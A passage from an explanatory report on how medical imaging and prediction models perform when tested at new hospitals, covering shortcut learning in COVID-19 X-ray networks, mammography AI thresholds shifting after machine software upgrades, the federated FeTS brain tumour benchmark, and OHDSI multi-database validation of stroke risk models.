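Two years later, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. They often took images of patients with COVID-19 from one source and images of patients without it from another. In such a dataset, any systematic difference between the sources separates the two groups perfectly.

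DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind by training networks on each of two datasets, and tested them on both. The first dataset combined 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites with 112,120 older NIH images. The second was meant to be fairer, because both its sources came from the Valencia region of Spain.

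The networks had AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on. When they were tested on the other dataset, the AUROC was 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Taking both sources from one region did not solve the problem.

The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They applied the stricter label because a difference in the cases could have explained the gap. Journals tend to print clear cases, whereas the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

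They then edited the images to see what the networks responded to. In one example, a network gave an X-ray without COVID-19 a probability of about one in a million of showing the disease. After the researchers pasted in the left-right marker from an X-ray with COVID-19, the probability rose to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The opposite swap lowered the probability for the image with COVID-19 only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature the network used.

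Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, an account of the later journal version, reports the researchers' advice that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases. The same rule makes sense for a shared testbed, because the organisers can then calculate the AUROC within each site, where recognising the hospital gives a model no advantage.

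### Shortcuts that work everywhere

Testing at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that some of the accuracy that remained on the second dataset may also have come from shortcuts.

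Chest drains are a clearer example, because hospitals everywhere use them. A model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs could do well at a hundred hospitals and still miss one in an emergency patient who has no drain yet. Fixing this requires different test cases rather than more sites. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* left out the images with drains, and performance fell on both of the public X-ray collections it examined. A central tester can do this as easily as a hospital, and perhaps more easily, since someone has to find and label the drains.

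### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The differences described so far were all between places, but at a breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, the important difference was between one month and the next.

Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past breast X-ray screens from 2016 to 2019 at the British screening service in Aberdeen. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, while the service had recalled 5%. Kheiron had trained Mia partly on images from an older X-ray machine by the same manufacturer as Aberdeen's, and had never evaluated it on the machine model Aberdeen used.

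Kheiron used a sample of Aberdeen's screens to set a higher threshold, and this exposed a second problem. Mia's recall rate had jumped on a different date for each of four machines. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, and Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrades and between 24% and 39% after them, while the first human reader's rate stayed between about 3% and 8% throughout. Because the machines were upgraded at different times, a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation.

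Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. With these thresholds, Mia recalled 13% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. With the original threshold, it would have flagged 298 but made about 16,000 more recalls.

If the service had tested Mia only once, before the upgrade, and kept the threshold it chose then, the recall rate would have roughly tripled after the upgrade with no warning in the test results. A shared testbed that evaluates a model only once at each hospital would also miss such changes, however many hospitals take part.

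### How often the machines change

Mammography machines process the raw X-ray signal into a picture that suits the human eye, and AI products work on the processed picture because hospitals rarely keep the raw data. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 machines across the United Kingdom. The audit covered seven models of machine, and each model was running between two and seven versions of its software. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines all used different processing settings. One unit with a Siemens machine had settings found nowhere else in the country.

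The audit did not run any AI, so it cannot show how many of these differences matter. It does show that identifying the machine is not enough, so a testbed would also need to record the software version and processing settings with its results. Machines already store this information in each image file, although each manufacturer puts it in a different place.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a system made by Google, where many of them work. The system caught more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 screens from 2015 and 2016 at five British services. In 2023 they ran it silently on new patients at two London services, with a threshold based on the older data. After about two weeks its recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for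 the first human readers, though its AUROC was still 0.98. They reset the threshold, and the rates for the rest of the study were 6.7% and 10%.

Most of the images in the older data came from an earlier model of machine. The system recalled 6.3% of women on that model, but 10.9% on the 4,692 images from a newer model by the same manufacturer. A developer who reported results separately for each machine model could have seen before deployment that the threshold might not hold.

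Recall rates are useful for this kind of monitoring because a service can measure them without knowing who has cancer. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure because cancers are rare, with only 73 among the 9,266 women in the London study. But Kelly and colleagues observed that recall rates vary from week to week with the women who attend, so a service needs enough screens to tell a faulty threshold from an unusual week.

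### When a new threshold is not enough

In Aberdeen and London, the AI still ranked the images well. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine on which ProFound AI, a commercial product, did not. The researchers ran the product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used Siemens, GE and Philips machines. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100.

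| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged with a shared threshold of 23 | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Best threshold for that machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers flagged with that threshold | 88% | 90% | 77% |
| Cancers caught by the radiologists | 84% | 95% | 94% |

Cancers that screening had found on the Philips machine had a median score of 28, compared with about 75 on the other two machines. With a lower threshold, the product detected more of them but still missed almost a quarter. There were only 35 cancers on the Philips machine, so the true share detected could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues chose each threshold on the same mammograms they used to test it, which probably makes the adjusted results look slightly too good.

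An executive of the manufacturer told the researchers that the company had trained the product on about six million images from more than 100 sites, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The collection was large and varied but apparently included few Philips images. If that caused the failure, the problem had more to do with the make of the machine than with the hospital, and a central test with enough Philips mammograms would have found it.

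### Holding out a hospital

A central tester can simulate the move to a new hospital by keeping all the data from one hospital out of training. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, does this with images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer. The images come from Camelyon17, an earlier competition with 1,000 slides from five hospitals. The competition's training and test data both included slides from all five hospitals, so a good result did not show that a model would work at a sixth.

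The WILDS version uses the 50 slides on which pathologists had marked the tumours, and cuts them into small square patches. A model must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which also uses the task, gives the sizes of the sets:

| | Patches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 slides from three hospitals |
| Test on familiar hospitals | 33,560 | The same 30 slides |
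| Test on an unfamiliar hospital | 85,054 | 10 slides from another hospital |

The difference between the two test results estimates how much accuracy a model loses at a hospital it has never seen. No hospital has to run anything, and every developer uses the same test.

Half the patches in every set contain tumour, so the test measures the effect of a new hospital's slides but not of a different rate of disease, which caused the problem in the pneumonia study. The familiar test uses patches from the same slides the model trained on, which makes it easier than a test on new patients at the same hospitals. The 85,054 patches in the new-hospital test come from only ten slides at one hospital, and the result might differ at another. A tester can reduce this last problem by holding out each hospital in turn, but that still can't test the effect of a future software upgrade.

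### Accuracy on the line

A hospital choosing between several models may not need to test them all itself. *Accuracy on the Line* compared the accuracy of many models on familiar data and on data from changed conditions, and found a strong, roughly linear correlation between the two for many kinds of change. Where this correlation holds, the model that does best on the central test also tends to do best elsewhere.

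This supports using a central test to choose a model, but not to predict how accurate the model will be at a new site. Accuracy there can be far lower than on the central test, and the position of the line relating the two depends on the site. After several models had run at a hospital, a testbed's organisers would know roughly where that hospital's line was, and could estimate a new model's local accuracy from its central score. The estimate would apply only to accuracy, and the hospital would still have to set a threshold.

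The correlation is not universal, however, and it was weaker on the Camelyon17 task, the one that involves a change of hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that it can even be negative, with models that are more accurate on familiar data doing worse on unfamiliar data. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data also contain many features irrelevant to the task. A model can use these features to fit the wrong labels, and relying on them then causes errors when the data change. Shortcuts can have the same effect. For simple linear models, the researchers prove that the error on new data must be large under certain conditions.

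The pneumonia study contains examples of both patterns. The three networks trained on the original data ranked in the same order on the mixed test set and in Indiana. The five trained on the artificial groups ranked in exactly the opposite order in Indiana from their order at familiar hospitals. The Indiana figures are too imprecise to establish the exact order, and each network's score at familiar hospitals came from a test set with the same imbalance as its training data. But a hospital that compares developers' own test results is in much the same position, since each developer has its own mix of hospitals.

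The line is thus a reasonable guide when the candidates face one common test and the test does not reward a shortcut.

The 2026 mammography studies mostly support the distinction between choosing a model and predicting its results. Google's system kept its AUROC in London, but its recall rate moved well away from the target. The exception is ProFound AI on the Philips machine, where it seems to have ranked cases less accurately. Neither study compared several AI models, so we can't tell from them whether the best model on a central test would also have been the best locally.

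Pretraining, which means training a model first on a large general collection, does not remove the problem by itself. The pneumonia networks and the main COVID-19 network were both pretrained on ImageNet, a database of ordinary photographs, and still learned shortcuts. Those networks are small by current standards, and ordinary photographs contain little about hospitals, so larger models pretrained on medical images may behave differently. The experience with ProFound AI suggests that the range of machines in the training data matters as well as the number of images.

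### The four questions applied to imaging

| | Good central result? | Materially worse elsewhere? | Would a more varied central test have shown it? | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network trained on two hospitals | Yes, AUROC 0.931 | Yes, 0.815 | Yes, by scoring each hospital separately | No, a research model |
| COVID-19 networks | Yes, above 0.99 | Yes, 0.70 to 0.76 | Yes, with public images | No, research models |
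| Mia in Aberdeen | Threshold set in earlier work | Yes, 48% recalled | Yes for the new machine, no for the later upgrade | Yes |
| Google's system in London | Yes, on older British screens | Yes for recall, no for AUROC | Partly, by reporting results for each machine | Yes, in a silent trial |
| ProFound AI on the Philips machine | Not reported for that machine | Yes, compared with other machines | Probably, with enough Philips images | None reported |

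The chest X-ray studies give little evidence that hospitals must do the testing. The researchers worked from images they had gathered in one place, and anyone could have downloaded the COVID-19 images. But adding more hospitals to the pool would not have been enough to prevent inflated scores. The pneumonia network's inflated score came from a pool of two hospitals with different disease rates, and a pool of ten whose rates differed as much could also inflate the score.

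Aberdeen is the most plausible example of a failure that only local testing would find, since the upgrade took place after any pre-release test. Even there, it is unclear how many hospitals need to repeat the testing. If the same threshold is right for every service that has that machine and software version 1.8, one service could measure it and the others could copy it. The Aberdeen researchers called for other sites to check this. If each service needs its own threshold, many will struggle to set one. Kheiron set Aberdeen's with a sample that included 200 confirmed cancers, and a small service would take years to collect that many.

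*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service used a later version of Mia on live patients in 2023. Because of the earlier Aberdeen result, the service paused all changes to the machines' hardware and software during the study. Kheiron recommended setting new thresholds before the study began, but the service could not arrange this in time and used thresholds from the older data. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, slightly more than before. Among 10,889 women, an extra human review of the cases only Mia had flagged found 11 cancers that the two usual readers had not recalled.

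A seven-month study can leave its machines' software unchanged, but a permanent screening programme has to upgrade it at some point. The programme would then need to test the AI on images from the new software before relying on the AI's recalls again.

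## Brain tumour models sent to 32 hospitals for testing

Most of the imaging studies so far relied on images that researchers had gathered in one place. In 2022 the organisers of the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition, instead sent 41 AI models to 32 institutions, which ran them on their own brain scans and returned the scores.

The models draw outlines around glioblastomas, a common and aggressive type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. Outlining a tumour is the first step in measuring it by computer, and doing this by hand is slow. Five of the models were new entries and 36 came from an earlier competition, the 2021 Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS) (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*). Both competitions gave entrants the same 1,251 training cases.

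Eight of the 32 institutions had also supplied scans for the BraTS test set. None of the scans from the other 24 were in the training data. Adding these 24 expanded the test from three continents to six and raised the number of test cases more than fourfold, to 2,625. Recruiting them was easier because the organisers drew on a network of 71 sites that had already trained a tumour model together, as *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* describes.

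### From the committee to the score

The organisers used MedPerf, the platform for federated evaluation run by MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. All the software travels in containers, which are packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run. Karargyris and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A committee defines the task, including which patients qualify, how to label them and how to score the models. It supplies one container that prepares the data, another that calculates the scores, and an example model.
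2. Each developer packs its model into a container of its own. A trial run checks that the model works with the committee's containers before the committee admits it.
3. Each hospital labels its cases and runs the preparation container, which converts them to a common format and looks for corrupted data. After another compatibility test, the committee approves the dataset.
4. The hospital downloads the models and runs them on the prepared data. The scoring container compares their output with the hospital's labels.
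5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. The central server stores the scores and a log of who ran what, but no scans and no models.

The final step lets the hospital control what it shares, but also lets it withhold results it dislikes. Hospitals have little reason to do this in a research competition, but one that had already bought the product being tested might.

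FeTS added its own check before any hospital received a model. The German Cancer Research Center ran each model on a few training cases in an isolated cloud environment and measured its memory use and running time. The centre also converted every container to a second format, because some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the usual one.

### The Dice score

The main measure in FeTS was the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's. An MRI scan consists of small cubes called voxels, each 1 mm wide in this test, and the score counts how many voxels the two outlines share:

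Dice score = (2 × voxels inside both outlines) ÷ (voxels inside the expert's outline + voxels inside the model's outline)

The Dice score measures how closely the model's outline of a tumour matches the reference outline, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). If each outline contains 1,000 voxels and they share 950, the score is 0.95. If each contains 100 voxels and they share 50, the score is 0.50, although the model has missed 50 voxels and wrongly added 50 in both cases. A model can therefore score lower at a hospital whose patients have smaller tumours, even if its errors are the same size.

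The score can also hide a serious error. If a patient has one tumour of 20,000 voxels and a separate spot of 200, a model that outlines the large one perfectly but misses the spot scores 0.995. The organisers also measured the distance between the edges of the two outlines, which is more sensitive to local mistakes. But to limit the effect of stray voxels, they ignored the most distant 5% of points, and a small enough spot could fall within that 5%.

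Each model outlined three nested regions. The enhancing tumour is the part that lights up after an injection of contrast dye. The tumour core also includes dead tissue, and the whole tumour adds the swollen and infiltrated tissue around it. Zenk and colleagues averaged the Dice scores for the three regions and compared the result with about 0.83, the average score between human experts who outline the same tumours.

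### Weak results at particular hospitals

The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, and the models generally did well at hospitals that had supplied no training data. But scores were noticeably lower at several institutions, usually for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. Zenk and colleagues call the drops in average scores moderate.

The leading models scored almost the same within a hospital, but their scores varied much more between hospitals. A hospital choosing among them would have gained little from testing them all. The central competition was also a good guide to the best models, since BraTS models took the first six places and the best new entries came seventh to ninth.

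Only one entry was designed to cope with unfamiliar hospitals. It recalculated some of its internal settings from each new scan and finished ninth. A single entry cannot show whether this kind of adaptation helps, because the models also differed in many other ways.

Even the best model failed badly on some individual patients, which the averages do not show. The organisers could examine these cases only where they held the scans themselves. In some, the model marked swelling from an unrelated disease as part of the tumour. In others, it missed a small enhancing spot away from the main tumour or labelled seemingly random areas as dead tissue.

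### Whether the hospital caused the failures

The leading models tended to do worse at the same hospitals, so something about those hospitals must have mattered. Their scanners may have produced images unlike the training images, their tumours may have been harder, or their labels may have been poorer. The agreement between the models doesn't show which, because they all learned from the same collection of patients and probably shared many weaknesses.

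Zenk and colleagues found low-scoring institutions and badly outlined individual cases both among the hospitals that had contributed other patients to the training data and among those that had not. If unfamiliar scanners were the main cause, the failures should have been concentrated at the new hospitals. But a model can evidently also fail at a hospital whose data it was trained on, so unfamiliarity does not explain every failure.

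This weakens but doesn't refute the case for blaming site differences. Failures may still be more frequent at new hospitals, and a familiar hospital may have changed its equipment since it supplied the training scans, as the breast screening service in Aberdeen did. To separate these effects, the organisers would have had to compare patients with similar tumours and similar scan quality at familiar and new hospitals, but they had too little information about the patients and scans. The hospitals had kept their images private, so the organisers couldn't see most of the evidence about why a model had failed. Some hospitals also contributed few cases, so a low average there may be partly due to chance.

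Part of the benefit of using 32 institutions may simply have come from testing on more patients. A tumour next to an unrelated brain disease is unusual at any hospital, and a test with 2,625 cases will include more such patients than a test with 570, the size of the organisers' central test set for another part of the competition. If such rare cases account for most of the failures, a central tester could find them by collecting more scans from the hospitals it already works with.

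### Wrong labels

A low score can also mean that the model was right and the label was wrong. After the competition, 16 of the institutions were able to share their labels for 1,201 patients. One of the organisers inspected them and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), with a median of five per institution. Some outlines were empty, full of noise or badly drawn, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases, annotators had marked blood as enhancing tumour. Both are bright on the scan taken after the dye, but blood is also bright on the scan taken before.

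The organisers removed the 125 cases, and the results did not change significantly. Zenk and colleagues suggest that this is because annotators had made some of the same mistakes in the training data. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour gets a high score when the hospital's expert has done the same.

The organisers also tested a quicker way to find bad labels. They took the model that had won BraTS in 2021, compared its outlines with the hospitals' labels and sorted the cases by Dice score. The fifth of cases with the lowest scores contained 54.4% of the major label errors. For the 1,201 patients, that works out as follows:

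| | Cases | Major label errors | Share of cases with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring fifth | 240 | 68 | 28% |
| All other cases | 961 | 57 | 6% |

Checking only the lowest-scoring fifth of the labels would thus find more than half the errors. But 172 of those 240 labels had no major error, and some of their low scores must reflect real failures by the model. Deleting every low-scoring case without looking would remove the failures that the test is supposed to find. The method would also miss errors that the model shares with the annotator, such as marking blood as tumour. A hospital could run the same check itself, with its own radiologist looking at the flagged cases, and no scan would have to leave the building.

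The other institutions held more than 1,400 cases whose labels the organisers never saw. If errors were as common there, about 150 bad labels remained in the results.

The way the hospitals made their labels may also have favoured the models being tested. To save time, the organisers gave the hospitals in the network a tool that drew a first outline with three models trained on BraTS data, and asked local experts to correct it. Experts who start from a model's outline are likely to leave borderline areas as they are. The labels will then resemble the output of BraTS-trained models, which is what the competition was testing. This may be one reason why the best model's median score was higher than the usual agreement between two human experts, and it could also inflate the scores at new hospitals. Having experts outline a sample of tumours from scratch would show how large the effect is, but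 Zenk and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Labels remained a problem in the second FeTS study, which began with scans from patients who had already had surgery or other treatment. In 2024 MLCommons reported that each institution usually relied on its own expert to label scans, and that differences in the experts' experience made the labels inconsistent. The group was considering three remedies: checking labels with pretrained models, measuring each annotator's skill, and having a central pool of experts label the scans remotely. A central pool would make the labels more consistent, but the hospitals would have to let outsiders see their patients' scans.

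### What standard preparation removes

Before any model ran, software processed the scans at every hospital in the same way, aligning them to a common brain atlas, resampling them to 1 mm voxels and removing the skull from the images. Every patient also had to have the same four types of MRI scan, taken before surgery.

Some of this preparation is unavoidable because the models were built for input in this form, and most would otherwise have failed on format alone. The preparation also leaves many local differences in place. Resampling does not sharpen a blurred scan, and aligning a scan to an atlas does not change its contrast or noise. If a hospital would use the same preparation software in daily work, the software is part of the system and belongs in the test.

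The preparation nevertheless removed some of the conditions that a local test is meant to sample. Patients whose hospital had skipped one of the four scans could not take part, although a radiologist would still have to treat them. The organisers also excluded cases because of errors such as faulty alignment and faulty skull removal. These errors are bad inputs in a test of the outlining model alone, but they are system failures for a hospital that plans to use the whole system, so excluding them made the system look more reliable.

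A testbed could measure this effect by running some models twice, once on the standard images and once on the hospital's original files, which each developer would prepare for its own model. The difference between the two scores would show how much error the standard preparation had hidden. The run on the original files would also show how often a model produced no usable outline.

### The work of running the test

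Computing time was not the main difficulty. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), or about 75 seconds per outline. An institution with 82 cases, the average in FeTS, would have needed about three days.

Setting up the software took several weeks. The organisers began with a few institutions to identify the most common problems, then had each site run a reference model on practice cases and on its own data. Many problems still came up because the hospitals' computers differed so much. The organisers could not log in to fix them, so they worked through log files, emails and video calls with staff at each site. Zenk and colleagues call this communication a primary bottleneck.

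Five institutions could run only some of the models. Entries built on the organisers' recommended software base worked everywhere, but the converted BraTS entries did not run on some hospitals' graphics processors. Four institutions were missing so many results that the organisers left them out of the ranking. These missing results may hide a bias, since hospitals with unusual computers may also have unusual scanners or less technical support.

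Karargyris and colleagues report that MedPerf's early users, some of them from FeTS, complained of thin documentation and unhelpful error messages. The team has since rewritten the documentation. They also note that hospitals' data-sharing agreements often take several months or more to negotiate. MedPerf can replace part of that negotiation with standard terms because the data stay at the hospitals.

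The institutions that did this work had already collaborated, and hospitals new to such a project would probably need more help. Repeating the test should take less work, since the software is already installed, but Zenk and colleagues warn that changes in staff, hardware or software at any site can stop the setup from working. The 2026 review *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that the competition's 2024 edition used the central BraTS data and that the best average Dice scores in that edition were 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the region.

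Another way to save labour is to keep prepared data permanently ready at each site. Baker, Panta and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for brain-scan research in *Linking public and private neuroimaging data with decentralized analysis via NeuroFLAME Vaults*. A researcher can run an analysis across several sites without arranging for all of them to take part at the same time. The team used the system for statistical studies of conditions such as schizophrenia, but it could also be used to test models. However, the stored data go out of date when a hospital upgrades its scanner.

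### The platform since 2022

The second FeTS study trained a model on 10,208 brain scans at 53 sites, and the scans stayed at their own sites. Seven sites in North America and Europe then tested the model on another 1,568 scans. For this test, MLCommons added a web interface to MedPerf so that hospital staff no longer had to type commands. Evan Calabrese, who leads the study, said that the sites could work on their own schedules without live support or significant delays.

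That is a clear improvement on weeks of video calls, although the comparison favours the new interface. The new test involved seven sites and one model, whereas the earlier one involved 32 sites and 41 models, and Calabrese's comments come from the platform's own announcement. The announcement gives no scores for individual sites, so it shows that the test ran smoothly but not how well the model did.

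*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two organisations launched a version of MedPerf that runs in trusted execution environments, the sealed hardware described earlier. Developers who would not send a commercial model to 32 hospitals may be willing to use this version, because it keeps the model's code hidden. It could also prevent the failures that left gaps in the 2022 results, because every model would run on the same type of Google machine with the same graphics processors.

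In exchange, the hospital must let its encrypted data leave the building. Sealed hardware also does not improve the labels. If organisers cannot see the scans, they cannot repeat the inspection that found 125 bad labels, and each hospital would have to check its own.

Mitchell also reports that a model in this validation work reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. A gap that large would matter in almost any use, but the article does not name the model or the institutions, give the number of patients, or define "accuracy". It is unlikely to be the share of voxels classified correctly, because most of a brain scan is not tumour and a model that marked nothing would score well. If the figures are Dice scores, the lower one is far below the usual agreement between experts, and the cause could be the scanner, the patients or the labels. The two institutions may also be the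 best and worst of a large group, in which some hospital will do badly by chance. The figures are a reason to investigate the lower-scoring hospital, but they are weak evidence of how much models usually vary.

The organisers plan another round for 2027. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026) adds a task in which models must distinguish gliomas, the group that includes glioblastoma, from meningiomas, which grow in the membranes around the brain. The organisers acknowledge that tumour type is closely tied to the hospital that supplied the scan, so a model could score well by recognising the hospital, as the pneumonia networks did.

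### The four questions applied to brain tumours

The models did well in central testing, at least as a group. They included the leading BraTS entries, and their typical scores at the 32 institutions were also high.

Local testing gave worse results at several institutions, but it is hard to say whether the difference mattered, because the average drops were moderate and nobody measured whether a less accurate outline would have changed a patient's treatment. The individual failures are more worrying. Zenk and colleagues confirmed by eye that many were too severe to be ordinary disagreements between experts. They conclude that the models may not be ready for widespread use without being adapted to each institution. Even that might not be enough, since the models also failed at hospitals whose scans they had been trained on.

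A more varied central test would probably have revealed much of this. The organisers identified the typical failures from scans that they held centrally. Half of the institutions were also eventually able to share their labels, so a larger pooled test set was at least partly feasible. Federated evaluation was necessary only for the institutions that could not share. The organisers could not check the labels or look at the failures at those institutions, so they could tell that a model had done badly there but seldom why.

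No hospital is reported to have adopted, rejected or adjusted a model because of its FeTS result. The entries were research models, and the competition was held to compare them.

Zenk and colleagues recommend this kind of test as a second phase, after a smaller central competition has selected the best models. In 2022, sending out the ten best models instead of all 41 would have cut the computing by about three quarters. The hospitals would still have had to install the software, prepare their scans and label every tumour.

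## The OHDSI network and the number of sites a test needs

Each hospital in the brain tumour test had to install software and prepare its scans for a single competition. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international network of researchers with health databases, avoids much of the need to repeat such work for each study. Its members convert their records to a common format once and can then run any study written for that format, which makes it practical to test a model at many sites.

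### One program for nine databases

The format is the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model, which fixes the layout of the tables and the vocabulary. One hospital may record atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, under a billing code and another under its own code. After conversion, both records have the same standard code in the same column of the same table. A researcher can then write one program that selects the patients, computes their predictors, runs the model and calculates its AUROC. Each site runs the program on its own records, as in any federated evaluation.

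*Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction* (Reps, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used this arrangement to test five published models that predict stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. The models were run on nine databases from the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea. The patients were women newly diagnosed with the condition who had not had a stroke and were not taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots. The task was to predict which of them would have a stroke within a year.

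Once the researchers had rebuilt the models in OHDSI's software, the tests took less than 60 days. Published models often go three years or more before their first external validation.

The Dutch database held no hospital records of strokes, so the researchers could not use it to test the models. Two other databases had fewer than 100 strokes each, and the researchers left them out of the averages.

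| Model | AUROC in its original study | Mean and range, women aged 65 or over | Mean and range, women of all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATRIA | 0.72 | 0.61 (0.57 to 0.64) | 0.63 (0.58 to 0.66) |
| Framingham | 0.66 | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.63) | 0.64 (0.57 to 0.65) |
| CHADS2 | 0.82 | 0.58 (0.54 to 0.60) | 0.61 (0.56 to 0.63) |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.61 | 0.60 (0.55 to 0.62) | 0.63 (0.58 to 0.65) |
| Q-Stroke | 0.65 | 0.55 (0.53 to 0.56) | 0.57 (0.54 to 0.61) |

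No model's AUROC varied by more than 0.08 between databases, while CHADS2's AUROC fell by more than 0.2 from its original result. Part of that fall occurred because the study included only patients with no earlier stroke, which made one of CHADS2's main predictors useless. Earlier outside studies had also mostly found AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.7 for these models. Testing on a single good outside database would therefore have revealed most of the problem, and the network's contribution was to show that the models were mediocre nearly everywhere.

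The narrow range may also be misleading, because a database is often much larger than a site. Five of the nine databases were commercial American collections of insurance claims or health records, which cover patients from many hospitals. If a model failed at one of those hospitals, the average across all of them would hide the failure.

Only three of the databases came from individual hospitals or medical centres that had recorded strokes, and the two databases with too few cases were among them. At Ajou University Hospital in South Korea, 268 women were eligible and about seven had a stroke. ATRIA's AUROC there was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.87, so it could have been worse than guessing or very good. At Stanford the AUROC was 0.49, with an upper limit of 0.58, which might reflect a real local failure. But Stanford had only about 46 strokes among 3,366 women. Measuring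 an AUROC near 0.6 to within 0.05 takes about 100 cases, which would have required more than 7,000 women at Stanford's stroke rate.

*Prediction of Major Depressive Disorder Following Beta-Blocker Therapy* shows how a model's performance can seem to vary between sites when some have few cases. Its model had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.70 on three outside datasets with 15 to 26 cases of depression each, and 0.62 on all three of the others, which had 439 to 59,045 cases. With so few cases, chance can move the AUROC by about 0.1, so none of the three higher results on its own differs clearly from 0.62. Together they suggest there may be a real difference, but the results from the three large datasets are more reliable.

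The data used to build a model can matter as much as where it runs. *Wisdom of the CROUD* built a model of opioid use disorder on each of four American insurance databases and tested every model on all four.

| Model built on | Optum | Commercial | Medicaid | Medicare supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optum | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Commercial | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Medicaid | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
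| Medicare supplement | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The first two models did better on Medicaid patients than on their own held-out patients, so moving to new data does not always lower the AUROC. The last model, built on data from retired people that included only 144 cases, dropped to an AUROC of 0.59 among working-age people with commercial insurance.

Networks of this kind now run many kinds of study. In the United Kingdom, seven data partners ran common code for *Patterns and potential indications of WHO AWaRe Watch antibiotic use* (2026) and combined the results without sharing patient records. *Development and validation of a generalisable machine learning algorithm* (2026) tested a model that identifies patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that often scar the lungs, at three University of California hospitals. The university already kept the converted records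 of its medical centres in one data warehouse, so the model did not have to be sent to each hospital. A specialist at each hospital produced the labels by reading the charts of 250 patients without seeing the model's predictions.

### What the common format leaves out

The main gain is that a second test takes far less work than the first. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* notes that an analysis is easiest to move between databases that have the same structure. Shared code also removes one source of false differences between sites, because every site selects patients and calculates scores in the same way.

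But the format can't supply information that a site never recorded. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* used three OMOP databases with uniform coding, yet still could not rely on every variable existing in all three. Q-Stroke uses blood pressure, cholesterol, family history and a British index of deprivation, which American insurance claims rarely or never contain. Reps and colleagues left out the measurements and the index, and treated patients with no recorded family history as having none. The AUROC of 0.55 therefore measures a reduced version of Q-Stroke. That is the right test for an insurer that would run the model on the same claims, but a poor one for a clinic that measures blood pressure.

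The researchers also treated patients with no record of diabetes as not having it. This is a common choice, but a missing code can mean that the patient doesn't have diabetes, that another clinic diagnosed it, or that nobody recorded the diagnosis. Hospitals also differ in their billing codes, referrals and documentation, so the same code can reflect different practices at different hospitals. Conversion usually keeps the original code in a separate field, but a program that reads only the standard code ignores it.

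Data partners check their conversions. In *Temporal trends in epidemiology and patient characteristics of 36 cancers*, a 2026 plan for a study of twenty databases, each partner runs a standard set of quality checks, and a second tool looks for unexpected errors in the groups of patients. These checks can find an impossible date or a missing block of records, but they can't establish whether a doctor's diagnosis was right.

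Common code can also remove a difference that a deployer needs to know about. Reps and colleagues recalibrated every model on each database by fitting a line that converted its scores into local one-year risks. This was reasonable because many of the models predicted risk over ten years. But their calibration plots only show how well the models worked after local adjustment, and a hospital that installed one unchanged could get very different risks.

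### Estimating a score from summary statistics

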